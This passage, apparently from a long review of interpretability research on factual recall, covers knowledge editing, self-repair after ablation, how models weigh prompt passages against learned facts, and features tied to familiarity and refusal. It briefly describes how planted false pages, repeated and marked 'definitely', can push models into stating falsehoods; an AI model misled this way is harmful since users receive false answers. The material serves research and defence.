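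Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they say that all nine methods collapse on all four of their datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, the same MEMIT edits produced the new answer for only 6.2% of negated prompts, compared with 77.5% of ordinary ones. In their other, more convincing test, they asked edited Qwen2.5-7B models whether the new statement was true or false. On the first dataset, the MEMIT-edited model completed 93.4% of the sentences with the new answer but judged only 37.3% of the same statements true. One possible reason is that models store the same fact at least partly separately for different task formats, as *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds. An edit based on sentence completion could then miss the parameters that the model uses for true-or-false questions.

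### Following one fact through the layers

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers a model needs to recall a fact. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), using 2,000 prompts for each model that it completed correctly with a single token. Their running example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which should produce "German".

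The first experiment measured how many layers have to process the name. A patch called "lock" takes the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer and copies them into every later layer, so the name gets no further processing. The rest of the prompt runs as usual. If the model still answers "German", the name's vectors already contained enough information for later layers to work out the answer. The earliest layer where this happened was 4.6 on average in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, though for a few facts it was as late as 15 or 20.

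The second patch, "isolate", tests which of the earlier layers were necessary. It uses another prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English". The researchers choose a few layers to process Merkel's name and pass the vectors for her name directly from each chosen layer to the next. At every layer in between, they replace those vectors with the ones from the Gates prompt. If the model still answers "German", it did not need the skipped layers to process her name.

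In the paper's illustration, the search starts with a jump from the embeddings straight to layer 5, and the model answers "English" instead of "German". A jump to layer 4 keeps "German", so layer 4 becomes part of the path. From there, the longest jump that keeps "German" is to layer 8. The search continues until the name needs no more processing. The result is called a minimal path because removing any layer from it should change the answer.

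| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer needed (average) | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Length of minimal path, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Last layer needed on alternative paths | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Length of alternative paths | 9.5 | 10.5 |

So a typical fact needed several layers. The paper's title calls the process non-contiguous. That describes Qwen well, but two thirds of Llama's paths used every layer up to the end.

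Hochman and colleagues found the alternative paths by running the same search without requiring it to end as early as the original path did. For about four in five facts, a different set of layers could also produce the answer. In about a third of cases, they could join the beginning of one path to the end of the other. They tried only a small share of the possible combinations, so there may be many more paths.

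A single finished vector is not always enough to produce the right answer either. When the researchers gave the later layers the final vector from the path but put Gates's vectors in all the earlier layers, Llama still answered correctly for 55.5% of facts and Qwen for 44%. For the rest, the answer also depended on other positions in the prompt getting information from the name at earlier layers.

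Hochman and colleagues conclude that the model stores facts across several layers, but their evidence is stronger for distributed processing than for distributed storage. As they explain, a layer on the path may extract the fact from its weights, prepare the name's vector for a later layer, or convert the result into a usable form. A fact stored in a single layer could therefore need a path of six layers. The alternative paths are better evidence for distributed storage because they suggest that more than one set of layers can supply the same information.

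The paths also suggest an explanation for the editing puzzle. If recall takes several necessary steps, an edit can succeed by changing any of them, wherever the fact is stored. Hochman and colleagues did not edit any models to test this. The explanation also does not easily account for the edits that worked at layers 21 and 25 of GPT-J, if that model finishes processing names as early as Llama and Qwen do. Those edits are easier to explain if a strong edit overrides whatever is already in the residual stream.

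The alternative paths appeared only when the researchers interfered with the model. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses these deeper layers in ordinary runs or whether they are leftovers from training. The location of the paths also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received a copy of Merkel's own earlier vector instead of Gates's, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9, though their length barely changed.

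### When the model makes up for missing parts

Later components can make up for an ablated one, so ablation is a less direct test of whether a component is necessary than it seems. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more to the correct answer.

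Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also compensated by lowering it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was missing. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Suppose an attention layer adds 5 to the logit for "baseball" in a prompt about a baseball player. This is the layer's direct effect. If the layer is ablated, later layers restore 3.5 of this, so the logit falls by only 1.5, which is the layer's total effect. A researcher who looked only at the total effect would greatly underestimate how much the layer contributes in a normal run. McGrath and colleagues found that the two measures of importance often differed.

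Self-repair also occurs in other models and on text other than factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, on text like that used in training. The compensation was generally incomplete, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Part of it came from the rescaling of the residual stream before the final logits. Removing a head can make the stream smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges what remains. So some self-repair does not involve a backup copy of the fact.

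Calling a component "necessary" can mean that the model cannot answer without it, or only that the model normally uses it to answer. Ablation tests the first meaning. A model can sometimes answer without a component that contributes most to the answer in an ordinary run.

### What researchers can locate

The evidence for the broad stages of recall is fairly consistent. Hochman and colleagues found that models usually finish processing a name in the early to middle layers, which agrees with older studies. Hase and colleagues also accept that causal tracing helped reveal the role of MLP layers at the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

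The evidence does not support the narrower claim that each fact has its own layer. The claim may appeal partly because researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once when they draw tracing maps. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined this in a model that fills in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. Restoring ten layers at a time produced an early peak and a late one. When the researchers tested layers individually, no MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03, and the late peak was the sum of many small contributions. Restoring layers 0–8 together gave an effect of 0.936, close to the maximum, so the early region did matter, although no single layer in it could account for the answer.

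Even a perfect map of where a model stores a claim would not show whether the claim is true. The ROME formula is the same whether $v_*$ produces "Seattle" or "Paris", and most of the edits in these experiments deliberately inserted false claims. The lock test checks only whether the model's answer stays the same, not whether it is right.

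## What happens when the context contradicts what the model learned?

A sentence in the prompt can change a model's answer more reliably than an edit to its weights, as the "Imagine that" test showed. In everyday use, such sentences come from web pages, uploaded documents and earlier messages, and some of them are wrong. To study the resulting conflicts, researchers choose a fact that the model recalls correctly, put a contradicting statement before the question, and count how often the answer changes.

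Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested this with capital cities. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for Poland's capital. They counted "London" as following the context and "Warsaw" as following memory. They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to produce 62,992 prompts.

### How often the passage wins

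Recent commercial models almost always follow a sentence that contradicts what they learned if nothing else in the prompt competes with it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, many of them about who directed or wrote something. In the first condition, a false statement came directly before the question. In the second, the model answered first and then saw the same statement, introduced as a new source that disagreed. In two further conditions, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt specified which source to use. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false statement.

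| Model | Statement alone | After answering first | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |

The last column leaves out answers that matched neither source. About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies in that condition were of this kind, so its 53.4% does not mean that it kept its own answer in all the other cases.

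Instructions had the largest effect. Gemini hardly resisted the false statement by default, but it could when told to. Answering first also helped most of the models, though it helped GPT-5.5 only when the answer was a separate turn in the conversation. When a single message reminded GPT-5.5 of its answer, it still followed the false statement 98.2% of the time. The same reminder lowered Llama's rate from 84.7% to 70.0% and DeepSeek's from 96.0% to 80.2%.

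Without any document, the models answered only 40–62% of these questions correctly, so the false statement often replaced an answer that was already wrong. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) kept only facts that each model could recall, and the models still differed widely. When a passage put a named building in the wrong country, Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered country 2% of the time and Ministral-3-14B 91%.

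### What makes a model follow a passage

Two older studies that Jeripity Venkata describes seem to contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models still gave the answer they had learned about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support a false claim, and models answered in line with the claim about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to details in the name-swapped passages that still fit the original name. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment with the five models did not test it, and the two older studies were also three years apart.

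Better evidence comes from *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), which repeated the capitals experiment on 31 open models and added five other kinds of fact. Replacing the one-sentence contradiction with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model follow the context more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. Repeating the false sentence also worked. When it appeared twice, all the models in the Pythia family followed it 85–97% of the time.

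The stated reliability of a claim can matter even more. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B accepted a false colour 90% of the time when the prompt stated that the grass is "definitely" purple, and 14% of the time when this was presented as an unverified rumour. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" had almost no effect.

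Plausibility matters most when the model is supposed to ignore the passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established a model's own answer to each question, for instance about the origin of the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. They then showed it a passage and told it to answer from memory. GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 33.7% when the passage offered a plausible alternative, and 71.8% when the alternative was absurd, such as a dance party of tiny aliens. Many of the questions had more than one defensible answer, so these figures measure how often the model kept its original answer, not how often it was right.

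Facts that appear often in the training data are usually harder to override. Yu and colleagues found that models kept the remembered capital more often for countries that were common in the training text, and were less likely to accept a false capital if it was a common city name. Jeripity Venkata, who used Wikipedia page views as a measure of fame, found that GPT-5.5 gave up its first answer on 94.6% of the obscure questions and 71.0% of the famous ones. Yu and colleagues also found, as did Fouilhé and colleagues, that larger models tend to rely more on memory.

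Neither pattern is universal. The effect of frequency was clear in 17 of the 31 models Fouilhé and colleagues tested but disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models, possibly because they were trained on so much text that they learned even rare facts well. Some models also appeared to favor the context only because they had not learned the fact. The smaller Pythia models and all the GPT-2 models recalled none of the book authors in the test, so they had no learned answer for the passage to override.

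The wording of the prompt can matter more than all of this. When the prompt stated a false capital and then asked a question, Qwen3-14B gave the capital it had learned 0% of the time. When the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the equivalent for another country, the rate was 95%. Fouilhé and colleagues fed the models raw text without the usual chat formatting, so a chatbot's answers may vary less. Still, a single figure for how often a model follows its context reflects the prompt as much as the model.

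Models do not cleanly separate tasks that call for using the passage from tasks that call for using memory. Sun, Bai and Dredze found that contradictions made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence. When it had to interpret a passage and answer only from it, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on passages that matched what it had learned. GPT-4o had the same problem when it graded other models' answers. One passage recommended treating a toothache with motor oil, and GPT-4o marked down an answer that repeated this, although it was supposed to check the answer against a key based on the passage.

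### When the passage contradicts nothing

Extra text can interfere with recall even if it is true or irrelevant. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote questions that need one fact from the passage and one from memory. For example, a passage might state that Z-man was born on Earth, and the question would ask for the shape of the planet he was born on. They checked beforehand that the model knew the fact it needed from memory.

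On questions about invented organisms, Llama 3.1-70B chose "unknown" 23.9% of the time with no passage and 62.7% of the time with a passage that supplied one of the two facts it needed. Telling it to use its own knowledge brought the rate back to 23.9%, and putting both facts in the prompt reduced it to almost zero. The comparison with no passage is a little unfair because the models sometimes guessed an organism's properties from its name, and OpenAI's o1-preview chose "unknown" less often with the passage (46.1%) than without it (65.8%). Still, Llama had both facts available when given the passage and often failed to combine them.

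Cheng and colleagues report that irrelevant passages also suppress recall. On scientific questions, each model failed to use what it had learned in more than 60% of cases. Jeripity Venkata wrongly cites this figure as applying to all three kinds of knowledge in the study.

Irrelevant text can also make a model more or less likely to follow the context over its memory. Fouilhé and colleagues put about 128 tokens on plant cells between the false capital and the question. Pythia-2.8B then followed the false statement 93% of the time, up from 29%, while one Ministral model followed it 39 percentage points less often. Models seem to rely more on memory when the context is much longer. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) reports that this reliance keeps increasing as a conflicting context grows, as one would expect if attention to the relevant passage weakens.

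### Heads for context and heads for memory

Inside the model, "London" and "Warsaw" compete through additions to the residual stream. Yu and colleagues looked for attention heads that favoured one or the other. If $o_h$ is a head's weighted sum of values, $W_O^h$ its slice of the output matrix, and $u$ the vector that the unembedding matrix uses to score a token, the head's direct preference is

$$(W_O^h\, o_h) \cdot (u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}})$$

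A positive result favours the context and a negative one favours memory. In Pythia-1.4B, researchers identified an "in-context head" in layer 19 and a "memory head" in layer 15. Multiplying the memory head's values by −0.7 raised the share of in-context answers to 88% and cut remembered answers to 4%.

That is a large effect for one head out of 384, but a negative multiplier reverses the head's contribution rather than just removing it. A push towards Warsaw becomes a push away from it, so the result does not show that this head normally decides the answer. The method also transferred poorly to other kinds of fact. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) extended the idea to groups of memory heads and context heads in the later layers. Removing the context heads increased the use of memory by 44.0%, and removing the memory heads increased the use of context by 38.5%.

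*To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) found, as Yu and colleagues did, that it was harder to make a model recall what it had learned than to make it copy from the context. Farahani and colleagues pushed small models toward copying or recall by adding a vector to the residual stream. Inducing copying took a tenth of the strength needed to restore recall, and it worked at several token positions. Restoring recall worked only at the tokens of the false answer and tended to make the output less fluent.

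One reason may be that the passage can weaken recall before the final competition starts. In the three-stage account, MLP layers add a subject's attributes at the last token of its name. Paraselli and colleagues put the contradicting passage before the name, so the name's tokens could attend to it. When they blocked this attention, the models shifted strongly towards the remembered answer. When they also kept the MLP outputs from the run without blocking, most of the shift disappeared. The passage had therefore been changing what the MLP layers added.

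Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered country 83% of the time when the prompt showed a photograph of the building, compared with 2% when the prompt named it. Paraselli and colleagues attribute this difference to the model taking longer to recognise a picture, so that the passage cannot suppress the MLP layers in time. The larger Gemma-3-27B, however, showed little difference between names and pictures.

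Shih and colleagues looked for the signal behind "definitely" and "unverified rumour". They averaged the model's vectors for each kind of wording, using prompts in which context and memory agreed, and took the difference as a direction $s$ of length one. In conflict prompts, they then swapped only the component along $s$:

$$h'_{\text{rumour}} = h_{\text{rumour}} + (s \cdot h_{\text{definite}} - s \cdot h_{\text{rumour}})\, s$$

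They made these swaps at eight layers and in both directions. The paper reports that the swaps reproduce 30–68% of the effect of the wording, but this figure is the sum of the effects in the two directions. On average, a swap in one direction reproduced about a third of the effect in Qwen and 15% in OLMo. A direction learned from questions about colours had little effect on questions about materials, so there may be no single general direction that controls how much a model relies on the context.

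Entropy neurons may also restrain copying. These are neurons in the last MLP layer whose output points mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps nearly to zero. They hardly change the ranking of tokens, but they can enlarge the residual stream. The final rescaling then shrinks everything else in the stream, which makes the token probabilities more even and so raises their entropy.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, ablated 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model. When the prompt stated "Kentucky's official language is Japanese" and then repeated the sentence without its last word, the model answered "English" before the ablation and "Japanese" after it. But only 0.4% of the answers the model had given from memory changed to the context's answer, compared with 0.2% when the researchers ablated random neurons. Among answers that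 had matched neither memory nor context, 2.5% changed to the context's answer, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. Entropy neurons seem to restrain copying, but they account for very little of the choice between context and memory.

### The same head can switch sides

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* weakened the case for fixed context heads and memory heads by testing the same heads on two kinds of conflict. One was a single false sentence about a country's capital, as in Yu and colleagues' prompts, and the other was a coherent paragraph supporting the false capital. Of the four Gemma-2b heads that most strongly favoured the context's answer in the first kind, two favoured the memorised answer in the second. One head's effect on the probability of the context's answer went from +0.13 to −0.17.

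Whole layers also changed roles. Removing almost any attention or MLP layer made the remembered answer less likely when there was no conflict, but more likely when the context contained a coherent false paragraph. An MLP layer that helps recall Warsaw in one prompt can therefore help produce London in another. This makes sense because every component computes its output from the residual stream, which the passage has already changed.

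Interventions on several heads can also interfere with one another. With coherent false paragraphs, the probability of the remembered answer was 0.03. It rose to 0.12 when the researchers intervened on the best head and to 0.24 with the best three. With the best ten, it fell back to 0.14, even though each of the ten had helped when tested alone.

The paper's method selects heads that have the desired effect across all the types of conflict, saves their outputs from a first run of the model, and adds scaled copies of them in a second run. This could reverse the model's preference almost completely, even for coherent paragraphs. Heads can therefore still be useful for controlling the model, but the label "context head" only describes what a head does on certain prompts.

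### A correct document and a wrong answer

Conflict can also cause errors when the document is right. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for relevant text and adds it to the prompt. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) examines cases in which this text was accurate but Llama-2-7B-chat's answer contradicted it or went beyond it. The paper calls these answers hallucinations, meaning that they are unfaithful to the supplied text.

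The study used two scores. The first takes the document tokens that a head attends to most and measures how similar their final vectors are to the vector of the token being written. The second uses the logit lens to measure how much an MLP layer changes the predicted next token, as a proxy for how much the layer adds from memory.

For 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the first score was lower on average in hallucinated answers. The heads most closely linked to hallucination tended to be ones that copy tokens. These heads had usually attended to the right information, but the model lost it later. The late MLP layers also changed the prediction more in hallucinated answers than in faithful ones. To test for causation, the researchers disturbed the copying heads' attention and amplified the late MLP layers. Both interventions reduced the likelihood of faithful answers more than the same changes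 to other components did.

The second score measures recall only indirectly, since an MLP layer can change a prediction without recalling a fact. The combined scores were useful for detecting hallucinations but far from decisive. On one dataset, they ranked a hallucinated answer above a faithful one about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the best existing method and 50% for guessing. The researchers also tried strengthening the copying heads and weakening the late MLP layers whenever the detector gave a high score. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful.

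This correction suits documents that are known to be accurate. With a false document, the same adjustment would help the falsehood into the answer.

### What a fixed policy can achieve

Suppose that context and memory give different answers to questions with one right answer each. Let $c$ be the share of cases in which the context is right and $m$ the share in which memory is right. If a model follows the context in a fraction $f$ of cases, regardless of which source is right, its accuracy is

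$$f c + (1-f)\, m$$

This always lies between $c$ and $m$. As an invented example, suppose $c = 0.8$ and $m = 0.1$ for questions about recent events. Always following the context then gives 80% accuracy. But if someone has planted false pages among the documents, so that $c = 0.05$ and $m = 0.85$, the same policy gives 5%. Always following memory gives 10% in the first case and 85% in the second. Sun, Bai and Dredze also warn against both policies.

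Fouilhé and colleagues give a real example of the first case. A model trained before the 2026 World Cup final would have learned that Argentina were the men's football world champions, and a sentence in the context reporting Spain's victory would correct that. The model could just as easily follow a false report of the same match written in the same style.

To do better than either policy, the model has to follow the context more often when the context is right than when it is wrong. Some of its tendencies help. When the prompt included Llama 4 Maverick's own earlier answer, the model accepted a false statement 83.0% of the time if that answer was wrong and 56.6% of the time if it was right. The other four models showed no significant difference. Resistance to absurd claims and rumours also helps, but someone writing a false page can weaken that resistance by making the claim plausible, repeating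 it and adding the word "definitely".

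## Does the model register whether it knows the answer or whether a statement is true?

A model could choose better between a passage and its memory if its internal vectors indicated which one was right. Researchers have looked for signals of familiarity, correctness and truth that might help. Suppose a user asks for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Familiarity is whether the model recognises his name. Correctness is whether the title it is about to give is really one of his papers. Truth is whether a statement the model is reading is accurate, such as a sentence in the prompt that credits him with a particular paper. A model can recognise his name without having learned any of his titles, so evidence for one signal is not evidence for the others.

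Most of the studies use a measure called AUROC to report how well a signal separates two groups, such as right and wrong answers. AUROC is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value near 0 means the signal separates the groups well but ranks them in reverse.

### Familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for a familiarity signal in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

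They then used sparse autoencoders to split the residual stream at the last token of each name into features. For each feature, they took the share of known names that activated it and subtracted the share of unknown names that did. To find features that worked for names in general, they chose those with the best minimum score across the four categories. The best ones were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". Another was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song.

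Changing these features changed whether the chat version of the model refused to answer. Adding the unfamiliarity direction to the residual stream made the smaller model refuse almost all of the researchers' questions about unknown names, and it also refused to say where LeBron James was born. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the familiarity direction reduced refusals only slightly on average, but in one case it made the model invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream itself, so these tests are better evidence that the features can affect refusals than of how much they do so in an ordinary run. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

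The features affect recall as well as refusal. In the three-stage account of recall, late attention heads carry a subject's attributes from its name to the final position. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads give more attention weight to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unfamiliarity direction at a known name lowered that weight, and adding the familiarity direction raised it.

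Here, an earlier layer does mark part of the text so that later heads give it less weight, but the mark indicates an unfamiliar name, not a false statement.

### Refusal as the default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that recalled Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin. The researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise. When the model had to continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, it apologised and said it could not find a record of him.

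The researchers traced the difference to features that they call "can't answer" features:

1. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant turn on the "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default.
2. "Unknown name" features strengthen them. These also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.
3. "Michael Jordan" activates features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the features behind the refusal. The model can then answer "Basketball".

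To test this, they activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt. The model then named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

Other interventions did not go as expected. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' natural activity to have interesting effects. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

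They then examined an error that occurred without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it could not confidently name any. Several known-entity features were active in the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too.

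The familiarity signal was arguably right here, since the model did recognise Karpathy. The mistake was treating a familiar name as a sign that it could answer this particular question. This is only one example, and Anthropic does not estimate how many of Claude's errors arise this way.

### A signal that the model may not use

Some models have a familiarity signal but never use it. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested models on 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, and 240 invented ones. Probes read each model's internal vector at the end of a question such as "Who is …?", before the model wrote anything. In the largest model from each of four families, the probes separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.79, so some of the signal could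 come from how natural a name looks.

Three of these four models gave 1,600 answers each, 400 of them about invented people and cities, and never declined. The fourth, Gemma-4-12B, declined 52–64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for cities. Its refusals therefore depended on both the kind of question and how familiar the name was.

Brzezinka could still control those refusals through the familiarity direction. Pushing the model towards "unfamiliar" for well-known athletes raised the refusal rate from 24% to 100%. Pushing it towards "familiar" for obscure and invented athletes lowered the rate from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who did not exist. Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal and mostly turned the text into nonsense. However, Brzezinka applied the push to every token the model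 wrote, so the result does not show that the model's ordinary refusals depend on this direction.

The signal also seems to reflect how much text about a name the model was trained on. In models trained heavily on Polish text, the probe's score rose with the number of views of a person's or city's Polish Wikipedia page, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In the other models, the correlation was at most 0.11. In one model, further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 without changing the architecture.

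### Will the coming answer be correct?

Familiarity is a useful but rough guide to correctness. A model is more often right about people and places that appear more often in its training data. Bielik-11B, one of the Polish models, answered correctly 6% of the time for the least viewed tenth of names and 68% for the most viewed tenth. Its familiarity probe predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.81 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning.

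Ferrando and colleagues looked for a more direct signal in the chat version of an earlier Gemma model. They searched for features whose activity differed between right and wrong answers, excluding questions the model refused. The best feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on sentences about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

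Such a feature could track the model's uncertainty, its errors or both, because the two usually go together. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tried to separate them using about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities $p_i$ that the model gave to the four options:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \log p_i$$

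The researchers classed the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and set the middle half aside. They linked a feature to uncertainty if it was more active on uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones, and to error if it was more active on confident wrong answers than on confident correct ones. "Pure" features met only one of these criteria, and "confounded" features met both.

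In Llama-3.1-8B, this gave 700 pure uncertainty features, 255 pure incorrectness features and 102 confounded ones. Some of these may have qualified by chance, since the researchers tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests.

They next set features to zero and checked whether accuracy changed. In Llama, 68% of the pure incorrectness features had almost no effect when suppressed one at a time. In Gemma-2-9B, only 42% had no effect, so the paper's statement that most were inert fits Llama better. The average change was 0.03 percentage points or less in both models. By contrast, suppressing a single pure uncertainty feature in one of Llama's last layers cut accuracy by 10 points.

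The inert features were active when the model was wrong, but suppressing them did not correct its errors. They may only accompany errors, though other components could also have compensated for the suppression, as they do after other ablations.

The category of pure incorrectness features is not very stable either. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median entropy instead of using only the highest and lowest quarters, just 7.5% of these features in Llama and 16.4% in Gemma kept their label. Most of the rest became confounded. The researchers argue that the stricter cut-off picks out the cleanest features, but the line between uncertainty and error seems to depend heavily on which cut-off is used.

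The confounded features were better at predicting errors. Three of them, from layer 18 of Llama, predicted whether an answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.787. The entropy of the model's output did slightly better, at 0.805, so the features are not evidence of self-knowledge beyond what the output probabilities already show. The features' advantage is that they are available halfway through the model.

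The three features could also help a system decide when to abstain. Llama got 62% of all the questions right, but 81% right on the 53% of questions where the features predicted at least a 60% chance of success. When the researchers gave the model "I don't know" as a fifth option, it answered 91% of the questions and got 64% of those right. Using the three features at a similar coverage of 90% gives a fairer comparison, and accuracy was 66%, only two percentage points higher.

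Switching off 55 confounded features raised Llama's accuracy slightly, from 61.9% to 63.0%, but made the model far more confident, with its average entropy falling from 0.824 to 0.205. An entropy of 0.205 corresponds to putting roughly 95% probability on one option. Patel and colleagues count the drop in entropy as an improvement, but a model this confident is badly calibrated if it is right 63% of the time.

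### Does the probe read the model or the question?

A probe can predict errors without detecting anything about what the model knows. For instance, questions that mention a recent year are more likely to be about events after the training data ends, which the model is more likely to get wrong. A classifier could learn this pattern from the question alone, and a probe could learn it from an internal vector that merely encodes the question.

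*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) therefore compared each probe with classifiers that saw only the prompt. These classifiers used the question's words, length, topic and any years it mentioned, and sometimes a human label for its expected difficulty. The main tests used three small models, with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. The table gives the probe's lead over the best of these classifiers, in percentage points, on Kazei's own question set, ConfabQA, and on two established question sets.

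| Model | Refusal or wrong answer? (ConfabQA) | Correct answer? (PopQA) | Correct answer? (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.4 | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.3 | not compared | not compared |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 24.9 | 21.3 |

Llama's internal vectors predicted whether its answer would be correct far better than Qwen's did. Size does not seem to be the reason, since a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lead of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Llama's many refusals are not the main reason either, because its lead was still 20.8 points without them. The Llama probe also worked on other question sets without retraining, keeping 81% of its margin over always guessing the more common label. On new sets, the Qwen and Gemma probes did worse on average than that guess.

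Kazei suspects a difference in training. Llama 3's developers included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it tended to get confidently wrong, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This explanation is plausible, but the model families differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet tested it by changing only this stage. All the probes read the vector before the answer began, so they could also have missed signals that appear while the model is writing.

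Refusing and being correct also turned out to be separate in Qwen. Kazei added a single vector, the refusal direction, at the last token of the prompt. Each group had 30 questions, so the percentages are rough.

- With a strong push towards refusal, 97% of answers that had been wrong now opened with typical refusal words such as "As of". Only 30% ended as refusals, and most of the others went on to give an answer anyway.
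- With a push away from refusal, 93–100% of correct answers stayed correct. Questions the model had refused mostly got wrong answers.
- With a strong push towards refusal, only 53–57% of correct answers survived, often after a refusal-like opening.

Forcing the model to begin with the refusal words, without changing any vector, led to a refusal about as often as pushing along the direction did, so the direction seems to control how the answer starts more than what the model can recall. Removing the reluctance to answer did not uncover hidden facts. A similar push along the direction that best predicted correctness had no comparable effect.

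Qwen also had the opposite default to Claude, attempting an answer unless something triggered a refusal. All 147 of its refusals on ConfabQA were to questions about events after its training data ended. Llama declined 97.5% of such questions that it did not get right. These results, and the three models that never declined to answer about invented names, suggest that default refusal comes from how developers train a model and not from the transformer design. Kazei writes that a model that refuses must encode that decision somewhere, but correctness is "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent".

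### Knowledge that does not reach the output

A model may store more facts than it states. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give this idea a precise definition. For each question, they collect correct and incorrect candidate answers and form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. A scoring method $S$ then measures knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

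$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(\text{correct}) > S(\text{incorrect})}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

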